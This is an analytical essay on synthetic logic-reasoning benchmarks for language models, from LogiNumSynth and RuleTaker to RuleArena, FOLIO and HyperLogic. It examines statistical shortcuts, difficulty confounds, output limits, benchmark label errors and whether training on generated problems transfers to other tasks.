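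The prompt asks for as many independent proofs as possible. A language model translates each step of the response into formal logic, and Prover9, an automated theorem prover, checks that the step follows from the premises it cites. The check needs no stored proof, so a valid route can't lose credit for being unusual. The table shows results for six models from 2025:

| Model | Found at least one proof | Share of all proofs found | Share found, problems with 2–4 proofs | Share found, problems with 8 or more |
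|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 59.6% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2% | 45.8% | 59.4% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0% | 39.8% | 53.8% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7% | 15.7% | 25.5% | 8.4% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 17.9% | 28.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 6.0% | 8.9% | 4.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models commit early to one route and fail to explore others. In one problem with four proofs, o3 gave several solutions that were all the same proof. This conclusion fits o3 better than Gemini 3 Pro. On problems with at least eight proofs, o3 found about 17% of the proofs when it succeeded at all, which could be as few as one or two. Gemini found about half, so at least four on average.

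A proof was easier to find when a problem had more of them. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp found a valid proof for 82.0% of the problems with two to four proofs and 92.7% of those with eight or more.

Prover9 made this scoring more reliable than a language model's judgement. The combined method agreed with the four human markers, all co-authors of the paper, on 95% of whole proofs. Language models that were given the stored solution and judged the proofs directly agreed with the markers on 71% to 84%. In one case, QwQ-32B left out the rule that connected its premises to its conclusion. The language models accepted the step, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves, but Prover9 rejected it.

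The model that solved the problem about Garey lost half its credit for a similar omission. Leaving out a premise makes a formal proof invalid, but the same omission in a summary written after the model has finished reasoning may be weak evidence of how it reasoned.

### Searching for the right numbers

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) scores steps without summaries or formal proofs. It generates engineering problems from 150 templates that calculate every intermediate quantity. A program searches the model's response for each of these values, in any wording and any order. If the program doesn't find a value, a language model is given the correct value and judges whether the response reached it.

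The current version of the benchmark covers models from 2026, and the best of them get nearly every final answer right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7%, but the program found an apparent arithmetic error in 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Claude showed more calculations per response (5.3 against 3.3), but that explains only a small part of the difference. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still included 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate values, when at most 17.5% would match by chance.

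This method would suit LogiNumSynth's numeric steps, but a conclusion such as "Mira follows Dave" contains no number to search for. It also can't detect a wrong rule that happens to produce the right value. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The automatic checks caught none of them, and none of the four language models that judged the steps caught more than about a third.

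## Shortcuts and settings that move together

A dataset labelled "depth 6" may not test six steps of reasoning. Its problems may contain clues to the answer or be easy despite their depth. They may also differ from shallower problems in several ways at once. A model may fail because of how much it has to write.

### Clues in the statistics

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested the first possibility on problems that require only logic. Each problem is about one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It contains some facts ("Alice is smart") and up to four rules per adjective, each with one to three conditions. The task is to decide whether a given adjective applies to Alice. The wording never varies, and the reasoning depth ranges from 0 to 6.

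They trained BERT, which Clark and colleagues had also used. BERT can solve all these problems. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with *n* layers can solve any problem that needs at most *n* − 2 steps, by choosing its weights so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer carries out a round of forward chaining. They built the 12-layer version by hand, and it made no mistakes up to depth 10. They wanted to know whether training would produce weights that work as well.

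Drawing training problems evenly from all the possible ones would not work, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- Rule-Priority draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then uses forward chaining to find out which adjectives hold.
- Label-Priority first decides at random which adjectives hold, then draws facts and rules that agree with the decision. If "smart" holds and "sad" does not, it may write "If smart, kind" but never "If smart, sad".

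Both methods can produce every problem in the range, so a network that had learned the logic would do equally well on either. Zhang and colleagues made 560,000 problems with each method, trained one copy of BERT on each set, and tested both copies on both kinds of problem:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
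| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

The copy trained on Label-Priority problems was near chance on two-step Rule-Priority problems. Training on a mixture of both kinds seemed to fix this, giving at least 95.6% accuracy at every depth. But when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly so that conclusions had more alternative proofs, the accuracy of the network trained on the mixture fell to 65.8% at depth 4 and 55.2% at depth 6.

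The network had learned to use the number of rules as one clue. Adding a rule can make more conclusions follow but can never stop one from following, so the answer is more often "True" in problems with more rules. The answer was "True" for 49.9% of Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts is a clue for the same reason. The average length of the rules is another, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. These clues come from logic itself, not from a programming mistake. Their strength depends on the sampling method, which explains why a network that relied on them failed on the other kind of problem.

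To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set of Rule-Priority problems in which half the answers were true at every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the network trained on the original problems scored 95.5% on the original set and 88.3% on the balanced one. They attribute the whole drop to the missing clue, but the balanced problems also seem to be slightly harder, since a network trained on them scored 94.4% on them and 97.0% on the original ones. That probably leaves about 4.6 of the 7.2 points for the clue. Training on the balanced set also raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing one clue helped, but most of the failure remained.

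Removing all the clues this way would take too long. The program has to draw extra problems and throw away the surplus of the commoner answer. If a share *p* of the problems with some feature are true, a balanced set of *N* such problems requires

*N* / (2 × (1 − *p*))

draws. Of the Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the program needs about 5.5 times as many draws as it keeps. If the average length of a statement is also between 2.65 and 2.75 adjectives, 97.5% are true and it needs 20 times as many. Among those with exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and it needs 55.6 times as many. Balancing only the number of rules, up to 110, would have taken more than 200 hours on a 40-core computer. A network might also use combinations of features that nobody has thought to check.

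This argument applies to generators that draw problems at random and discard some. ScaleLogic avoids much of this waste by putting one correct derivation and three broken ones in the same text. All four candidates have the same number of facts and rules, so a model can't use those counts to pick the answer.

### Models that did not train on the task

A language model that has not trained on a benchmark cannot have learned that its problems with 80 rules usually have the answer "True", so BERT's failure is not evidence that GPT5-mini or Claude uses the number of rules to guess the answer.

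The clues remain in the problems, though, and they affect what a score means. Answering "True" whenever a Rule-Priority problem has more than 40 rules would beat a coin toss, so 50% is too low a baseline. Models also have biases, such as favoring one answer, and a bias that matches the labels looks like skill, as in the chains whose answer was always "True". Problems of the same depth can also differ in difficulty depending on the sampling method, so a score at depth 6 applies only to the generator that produced the problems.

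The risk of shortcuts returns in full when researchers train models on generated problems, as Wang and colleagues did with ScaleLogic, because reinforcement learning rewards a right answer however the model reached it. LogiNumSynth is less exposed to clues such as the number of rules because its answers are numbers, and a rule count doesn't help a model choose between 34 and 78. However, its rules that state a constant can still give the answer away.

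### Random problems tend to be easy

A generator can use a logic that allows very hard problems and still produce almost none. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* that RuleTaker did this. They built harder problems from 3SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3SAT problem lists conditions, each with three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The solver has to decide whether all the conditions can be met at once.

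Richardson and Sabharwal translated each condition into a rule about food. A shopping list obeys "If carrots and no steak, then apples" if it has no carrots, has steak, or has apples. The question is whether any list obeys all the rules. The problem gives no facts, so forward chaining has nothing to start from. A solver has to make an assumption, such as that the list includes carrots, follow the consequences, and go back if they lead to a contradiction.

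How hard this is depends on the number of rules per food. With 10 foods there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. If "no" is as likely as not in front of each food, a random rule excludes one list in eight, so the average number of lists that survive *m* rules is 1,024 × (7/8)^*m*:

| Rules | 20 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of lists that obey them all | 71 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.02 |

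A solver soon finds a solution to a problem with 20 rules and quickly reaches a contradiction in one with 80. The hard problems lie in between, where about half have a solution and the number of rules is little help in predicting which ones do. Richardson and Sabharwal drew most of their problems from the region where the chance of a solution is between 40% and 60%.

They measured difficulty by counting conflicts in Z3, the theorem prover that also checked ScaleLogic's labels. A conflict is a point where the prover reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. RuleTaker's problems produced an average of 0.0 conflicts, compared with 3.4 for problems with 5 to 12 foods and 22 for a set with 20 to 50 foods. Specialists in 3SAT would consider all of these very small.

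Richardson and Sabharwal then tested two networks trained on RuleTaker on hard problems written with the same types of sentence. T5's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 57.7% and RoBERTa's from 98.7% to 59.6%, where guessing would score 50%. The networks had clearly not learned to reason with rules in general. It is less clear that backtracking was the particular skill they lacked, because the hard problems were also sampled differently from RuleTaker's, and BERT failed on problems that differed only in how they were sampled.

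Another of their experiments is better evidence that hard problems matter. They trained copies of T5 on problems with 10 foods and changed only the region from which those problems came:

| Training problems | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the hard region | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| From anywhere in a wide range | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| From the easy extremes | 88.4% | 77.1% |

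Training on a random selection was barely better than training only on easy problems. After training on more than 100,000 hard problems with 5 to 12 foods, T5 averaged 93.4% on new problems of those sizes, but it scored 51.8%, close to guessing, on hard problems with 50 foods.

LogiNumSynth's rules contain no "or" and no "not", so forward chaining always reaches the answer without guessing or backtracking. A count of conflicts would therefore be zero for every problem, including those in exHL-HN, where the logic is "extremely hard" because the derivations are long and the rules have many conditions.

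### Several settings behind one name

The "hard logic" of HL-EN and HL-HN combines greater depth with more conditions per rule. If a model does worse on HL-EN than on EL-EN, either change could be the reason. No dataset has deep problems with one condition per rule, or shallow problems with three.

A third difference doesn't appear in the settings. As mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues fixed the total number of facts, at 15 in the four main datasets, so harder logic leaves fewer distractors. The effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a derivation takes *n* steps with *c* conditions per rule, and its calculations need *v* further values. If it uses nothing twice, *n* − 1 of these requirements are met by earlier conclusions, and the rest have to be stated facts:

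facts needed = *n* × *c* + *v* − (*n* − 1)

When every rule has one condition, this is 1 + *v* at any depth. With an average of 2.5 conditions and five steps, it is 8.5 + *v*. The published derivations show the same pattern:

| Dataset | Value asked for | Steps | Facts used | Facts left as distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL-EN | Maryann's "iranian" | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| EL-EN | Ed's "reported" | 3 | 2 | 13 |
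| EL-HN | Hetty's "willing" | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| HL-EN | Charlton's "unusual" | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| HL-HN | Garey's "mean" | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| HL-HN | Granville's "withdrawn" | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| HL-HN | Suki's "alternative" | 6 | 18 | 0 |

The last derivation alone exceeded the total of 15. The number of distractor rules falls much more slowly, from 13 in Maryann's problem to 9 in Suki's. Liu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their scoring, so the cases don't give reliable averages for each dataset, but the formula predicts a similar decline.

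Fewer irrelevant facts should make a problem easier, while greater depth and more conditions make it harder. GPT-4o's lower score on HL-EN than on EL-EN combines these effects. The harder logic by itself may lower the score by more than this gap, because distractor rules alone lowered some models' accuracy by more than 20 points on QMFOL.

In exHL-HN the irrelevant facts come back in bulk, because the number of facts there is 15 times the depth, which runs from 7 to 10:

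| | HL-HN | exHL-HN |
|---|---|---|
| Possible statements in the world | 1,150 | 37,200 |
| Facts | 15 | 105–150 |
| Facts left as distractors (estimate for exHL-HN) | 0–6 in the published cases | 70–115 |
| Rules | 15 | 35–50 |

The estimate comes from the formula, using one step for each level of the specified depth. Larger numbers may partly explain GPT5-mini's much lower score on exHL-HN, but the lower score could therefore also come from having to find the relevant facts among so many others.

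### Scores in an implausible order

The order of the scores sometimes suggests that a test has measured something other than reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning scored 22.6% on EL-EN, while Phi-4, a model of the same size that was not built to reason at length, scored 89.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 66.4% on EL-EN but 77.4% on HL-EN, where the logic is harder. With 500 problems in each dataset, that gap is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-8B scored 31.4% on HL-EN with no solved examples in the prompt and 5.8% with one.

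Liu and colleagues suggest that examples can divert a model's attention. Unfinished or badly formatted answers are the other likely cause. The researchers list their sampling settings for the models they ran themselves, but they don't give an output limit or say how many answers were unfinished or unreadable, so their scores can't distinguish a model that reasoned badly from one that never finished.

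### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Output limits were at the centre of a public argument in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

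The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025 or before. They solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them a solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

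Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. The decisive objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had added pairs while keeping a three-seat boat, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for more than five pairs. The models had therefore lost marks for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than five pairs in a revised version.

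Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. A move takes about 10 tokens, so the models' limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 6,400 moves. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves and thirteen need 8,191, so thirteen is the first size that can't fit. Most of the models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list after each move. After correcting this, Lawsen argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

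Shojaee and colleagues answered that the errors come too early to be caused by a length limit or a decision to stop, either of which would only cut off the end of a solution. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves.

As in the branching graphs described earlier, a constant error rate could produce the collapse in their results without a sudden breakdown of reasoning, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which implies an error in about 0.67% of moves. At that rate it would solve 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine, and Shojaee and colleagues report that it collapsed at nine. A constant rate doesn't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten.

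Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers for each size and dropped those that did not follow the required format. The score of 18.2% can't be based on all 25 answers, since each would be worth 4 percentage points, but 4 right answers out of 22 would give that score. Dropping answers can raise or lower a score, depending on why the model departed from the format.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the test measures a different ability, because the program is a textbook example that can be written without keeping track of the disks.

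The claim that procedures did not help also has a flaw. The Tower of Hanoi procedure lists what to do at each stage, but the one for Checker Jumping, another of the four puzzles, is a search that tries every possible move and backtracks when stuck. Carrying out that search by hand could take longer than solving the puzzle directly, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

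Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request where the last one ended, which kept every answer short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. However, a mistake in any request still spoiled the whole attempt, so small errors could still add up. They ran each size ten times, which is enough to show a collapse but not to locate it exactly.

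The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves, yet struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat makes the puzzle easier because it allows a simple routine, in which one pair rows back and forth and takes another pair across each time. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule is never broken and the solver has no choices to make. With a boat for three, few sequences of moves work, and the solver has to find one. The number of pairs was supposed to set the difficulty but had little effect on it.

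### Checks

A computer could have found the impossible river-crossing puzzles in advance. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, few enough to search completely. Checking answers with a separate solver is worthwhile even for established datasets. When Richardson and Sabharwal recalculated the labels in a later version of RuleTaker, they found that about 1% were wrong. The solver can also count conflicts, which shows whether a "hard" setting ever requires a search.

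To look for statistical clues, a benchmark's makers can train a very simple program to predict the answers from counts alone, such as the numbers of facts and rules and the average rule length. Its score is the baseline that a language model has to beat. The makers can then write a second generator that covers the same problems by another method and compare the scores.

Editing existing problems is another way to find shortcuts. Gaskell and colleagues trained a network to choose edits that would fool models trained on RuleTaker. It could negate the question, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule that leads to the same fact, and a solver recalculated the answer after each edit. The best of the target models got 28.6% of the edited problems wrong, compared with 10.4% when the edits were random. Recalculating is essential because an edit can change the correct answer. For example,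 changing "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent" stops the rule "If Mark is smart then John is tall" from applying. Two standard methods that swap words for similar ones seemed to fool the model 81% and 84% of the time, but the true figures were 22% and 10%. Gaskell and colleagues' method needs only the target model's answers, not its weights, so it should also work on models that never trained on the task.

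A small change to LogiNumSynth's program would separate its linked settings. The program now adds facts until it reaches a total. If it added a fixed number of distractors instead, an experimenter could test every combination of two depths, two numbers of conditions and two numbers of distractors. With 500 problems for each of the eight combinations, the test would have 4,000 problems, compared with 2,400 in the published one. The program should also record each problem's shortest derivation, the number of facts that derivation uses and the largest number it produces, so that anyone can check whether these rose with the setting under study.

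For output limits, researchers can publish the limit, the share of answers that reached it, and two scores, one counting unfinished answers as wrong and one leaving them out. The two scores can differ greatly, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on CogniLoad's longest puzzles. Researchers can also test whether a model can write out a long answer by giving it the finished list of 255 moves to copy, since any failure would then be unrelated to solving the puzzle. When a model does better on a harder dataset, as Qwen3-30B-A3B did, reading twenty of its wrong answers on the easier one would probably show why.

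## What natural reasoning tasks ask for that these benchmarks do not

A LogiNumSynth problem contains every rule the solver needs, and each rule states exactly when it applies. Someone working out a baggage fee or a tax bill has more to do before the calculation can start. A generated world removes at least five kinds of work:

- Deciding which rules apply. An airline charges different fees for domestic and transatlantic flights, and a passenger flying from Chicago to Rome through Boston has to work out which fee covers her suitcase.
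- Supplying unstated premises. "The bus takes half an hour and the shop closes at six" is a reason not to catch the 5:45 bus, but only for a reader who adds that a closed shop sells nothing.
- Resolving vague terms. A lease requires the landlord to make repairs "within a reasonable time" and gives no number of days for a broken boiler.
- Handling exceptions and conflicting sources. A library lends books for three weeks but new books for one, and the sticker inside a new book gives a later date than the website.
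- Using what a relationship means. If Ana is Ben's mother, she is older than Ben and he is not her mother. If Dave visits Mira in LogiNumSynth, nothing follows without a rule about visiting.

Distractor rules test a small part of this, because a solver has to reject rules whose conditions do not hold. But the conditions are exact, so rejecting a rule never takes judgement.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LogiNumSynth's relationships are meaningless and that its rules use only "and" and "if-then". Others could add "or" and "not", but handling exceptions would take more than new connectives. In "A checked bag costs $40, but members pay nothing", both rules apply to a member's bag, and a reader knows that the exception overrides the general rule. LogiNumSynth's generator would discard the exception as a contradiction. Its language can express the policy only by listing every case, with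 one rule for members and another for non-members.

### Real rules, generated cases

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 95 real rules. Ten come from American Airlines' baggage policy, 31 from US income tax forms and 54 from the agreements that govern NBA player transactions. The rules average nearly 400 tokens each, and those in a single prompt can total 20,000.

The 816 problems are less natural than the rules. For the 300 baggage problems and 300 tax problems, a program draws a random passenger or taxpayer, and a script calculates the answer. Zhou and colleagues set the difficulty by the number of bags or tax forms. People who knew the NBA's rules wrote the other 216 problems, in which the model must decide whether a set of trades and signings is legal and, if not, identify the violation. The table shows the share of correct answers from three 2024 models that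 saw no solved example:

| Model | Baggage, easiest | Baggage, hardest | Tax, easiest | Tax, hardest | NBA, easiest | NBA, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 54% | 21% | 72% | 19% | 44% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 1% | 32% | 0% | 38% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0% | 42% | 0% | 40% | 24% |

One bag in the test measures 36 × 14 × 14 inches and weighs 98 pounds. Its dimensions total 64 inches, over the limit of 62, which incurs a $30 fee, and its weight incurs a $200 fee. Only the higher fee applies, but a model added them and answered $230. LogiNumSynth can express the step the model got wrong, since its rules can take a maximum. It can't express the earlier steps, because its conditions only test whether two numbers are equal, and the fees depend on whether a bag is over 62 inches or 70 pounds.

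Models often missed rules they needed. On the easiest baggage problems, GPT-4o used 62% of the rules it needed and applied 86% of those correctly. The rules models missed most often were mainly those that apply only in some cases, such as the oversize fee. In the NBA problems, models also confused similar rules, such as two salary exceptions, one for teams under the salary cap and the other for teams over it.

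Zhou and colleagues also report that no model ever applied an irrelevant rule to a baggage or tax problem, but their scoring may have missed such errors. They identified the rules a model had used by having GPT-4o fill in a form laid out like the correct calculation, and such a form may have no place to record an extra rule.

Some of the failures were probably mistakes in procedure, since one solved example raised GPT-4o's score on the easiest baggage problems from 2% to 32%. On the hardest problems, the score rose only from 0% to 5%.

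*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) reports newer scores. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, solved 38% of the baggage problems, 7% of the tax problems and 25% of the NBA problems when it answered directly. The direct answers averaged 63 tokens for baggage and 28 for tax, too short to contain the calculation, so longer working might have raised these scores. Much stronger models have come out since.

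Nair and colleagues also rewrote the baggage policy as a logic program and found that 94 of the 300 baggage problems had more than one permitted answer, because the policy does not specify which of a passenger's bags is the free one and the total depends on that choice. They added an instruction to pick the cheapest option. LogiNumSynth's queries never have this ambiguity.

### Writing the problem before the logic

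A generator starts from formulas and writes sentences to match them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyperLogic* that this removes part of the reasoning, because solving a natural problem includes choosing a faithful way to model it. The alternative is to write the problem in ordinary language and work out its logic afterwards.

Each question in FOLIO, a 2022 benchmark, gives several premises and a conclusion in English, and the task is to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. The benchmark's makers also wrote a logical formula for each sentence by hand. *Logic-LM* (2023), a system that translates problems into logic for a solver program, used FOLIO as a challenging test because experts wrote it in natural wording.

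The natural wording made these formulas unreliable. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the 275 entries in one part of FOLIO and found wrong formulas in 117 of them (42.5%). In 49 entries, some of them among the 117, a sentence had more than one defensible reading. The two reviewers, both trained in logic, initially disagreed in about a tenth of cases about whether a sentence was ambiguous. They also corrected 17 of the stored answers (8.4%, which implies about 203 questions in total).

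When Brunello and colleagues used Z3 to derive answers from the original formulas, 18% differed from the stored answers. Most of the differences came from faulty formulas, but about 2% arose because the stored answer depended on background knowledge missing from the text. Generated problems avoid this dependence by construction.

Correcting the formulas raised three models' scores by 11 to 23 points, but those scores measure how well a model translates sentences into logic. The newest scores for answering FOLIO's questions come from HyperLogic's comparison of existing benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from 2026, scored 85.0%, 86.0% and 84.5% on 200 questions. If 8.4% of the stored answers to those questions are also wrong, a perfect reasoner would score about 92%, so some of the models' apparent errors would be errors in the benchmark.

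*LLMEval-Logic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, May 2026), the first version of the same team's project, had annotators write Chinese problems from real situations, such as roommates agreeing on a schedule or a library lending books. Z3 verified the answers to the 246 basic problems. AI agents then rewrote some of them into 190 hard problems with 938 sub-questions, adding branches, distractors and hypothetical changes.

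The best of 14 models solved 37.5% of the hard problems. LLMEval, which hosts the benchmark, lists this model as Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 36.7%. Gemini answered 76.0% of the sub-questions correctly, but a problem has about five sub-questions, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. If Gemini's errors had been spread randomly across sub-questions, it would have solved about 26% of the problems (0.76^4.9), so the 37.5% score is low in large part because of the scoring rule.

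HyperLogic replaced these problems with new ones. Its 195 basic problems use the same six rewriting strategies as the old hard set and have about as many sub-questions each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77.6% of them and Claude Opus 5 solved 74.2%. Because the problems changed, the rise from 37.5% does not measure how much models improved, but current models can clearly solve more than 37.5% of problems of this kind.

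It is less clear whether these problems test the skills that generated worlds leave out. A language model classified the wrong answers on HyperLogic's basic problems by cause. For each tested model, it attributed 50% to 64% of errors to missing a possible case or including an impossible one, and 12% to 26% to misreading a rule or condition. The rewriting strategies add cases to track, much as a generator's settings do. The team also clarified or removed ambiguous problems, so a solver rarely has to decide what a vague term means. Starting from a real situation therefore makes the text more natural, but most of the difficulty still comes from searching through cases.

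### Training on generated problems

If generated problems exercise a general skill, training on them should improve results elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on solved LogiNumSynth problems and tested them on 14 existing benchmarks. They used problems with easy logic to prepare the models for six maths benchmarks and problems with easy numbers for the other eight. Four of the benchmarks show the range of results:

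| Accuracy before and after training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 88.77% → 89.23% | 35.50% → 37.37% |
| FOLIO | 52.36% → 62.56% | 35.47% → 35.96% |
| LogiQA, exam questions on logic | 56.41% → 58.09% | 12.85% → 23.35% |
| RuleArena | 8.18% → 10.30% | 1.96% → 2.62% |

All 28 scores rose, which would be very unlikely if training had no effect and Liu and colleagues had run each test once. Most of the individual gains are too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen3-1.7B answered about 6 more of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly, and about 17 more of the 816 on RuleArena, a gain of 1.5 standard errors. Llama's largest gain was on LogiQA, where its score rose from well below the 25% expected from guessing to just below it. A model can score below chance by giving answers that the scoring program can't read, so training may mainly have taught Llama to answer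 in the expected format.

Qwen3-1.7B's 10-point gain on FOLIO is about two standard errors, and the two scores may not cover the same questions. Three of the four FOLIO scores in the table correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 203 (72, 73 and 127), but 52.36% does not. That score may exclude unreadable answers, since 100 correct out of 191 would give it.

The results table has one score per test and no results for a model trained on other data, so the gains could come from practice at any step-by-step task with a clear answer.

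Wang and colleagues ran better controls when they trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on ScaleLogic and tested it on eight sets of maths and science questions. The untrained model averaged 49.39%. Training on the richest logic at depth 14 raised this to 60.05%, a gain of 10.66 points, while training on plain if-then chains raised it to at most 52.00%. The main runs used a single random seed, but the larger Qwen3-8B gained a similar 9.60 points.

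For the controls, Wang and colleagues used the richest logic at depth 8 and changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | ScaleLogic problems | Eight maths and science tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35% | 49.39% |
| Reward for a correct answer | 90.30% | 55.72% |
| Reward for the right format, whatever the answer | 37.43% | 49.36% |
| Reward at random | 32.17% | 48.06% |
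| Copying correct proofs | 97.30% | 24.08% |

The gain needed a reward for correct answers, so exposure to the problems alone did not cause it. The logic itself may matter less. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on 3SAT problems, and after a similar amount of training its score rose to 54.10%, about three quarters as large a gain as ScaleLogic gave.

Longer responses could explain much of what the two kinds of training have in common. The model's responses grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training on ScaleLogic. Learning to write more would help with competition maths whatever problems the model had trained on. Training a control model with the same rewards on ordinary maths problems would show how much of the gain comes from training on generated logic problems.

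None of the eight tests requires a model to choose among real rules or decide what a vague term means. The transfer is between kinds of well-defined problems, so the 10.66 points are not evidence of how well a model reasons about contracts or tax law.

### Whether a test score predicts anything

Synthetic problems that are useful for training may not be useful as a test. If training on them improves a model's performance on natural tasks, the model has learned something that transfers. This does not show that models that already score higher on the synthetic problems also do better on natural tasks, which must be true for the scores to predict natural performance.

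The last row of Wang and colleagues' controls is a direct counterexample. The model trained to copy correct proofs had the best ScaleLogic score, 97.30%, and the worst score on the other tests, 24.08%. It had specialised in one kind of problem and lost much of its general ability. Liu and colleagues also trained their models on solved problems but saw no such collapse. This may be because their method adjusted a small set of added weights, and some runs used an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting.

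A model trained on the benchmark is an extreme case, and scores might still predict well among models that never saw it. The way to find out is to give many models both kinds of test and compare the rankings. HyperLogic's comparison offers only three models:

| Accuracy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (generated grid puzzles) | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SATBench (generated from 3SAT-style formulas) | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
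| LogicBench (generated from rules of logic) | 87.0% | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| HyperLogic, basic problems | 77.6% | 45.6% | 51.8% |

Two of the generated benchmarks are too easy to separate these models, so their scores can't predict the 32-point spread in the last row. LogicBench ranks the best model first but reverses the order of the other two. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the researchers chose these benchmarks partly to show that existing tests no longer distinguish strong models. Still, a generated test's scores can't predict anything unless the test is set at a difficulty where models differ, and that difficulty rises with each generation of models.

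### The case for a narrow test

A model could reach the same wrong baggage fee by missing a rule, misreading a table, making an arithmetic error or choosing a different free bag. Chung, Liu and colleagues argue in *DivLogicEval* that popular benchmarks may mix several reasoning skills and so measure logical reasoning unfaithfully. Real content also lets a model use what it remembers, as *SynthWorlds* showed by changing only the names.

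Missing knowledge or an ambiguous policy can't explain a model's failure on a generated problem, so failure on such a narrow test is more informative than success. A model that can't follow five stated rules in an invented world will probably struggle with a tax calculation that requires five rules and some interpretation, but a model that can follow ten may still fail at the interpretation.

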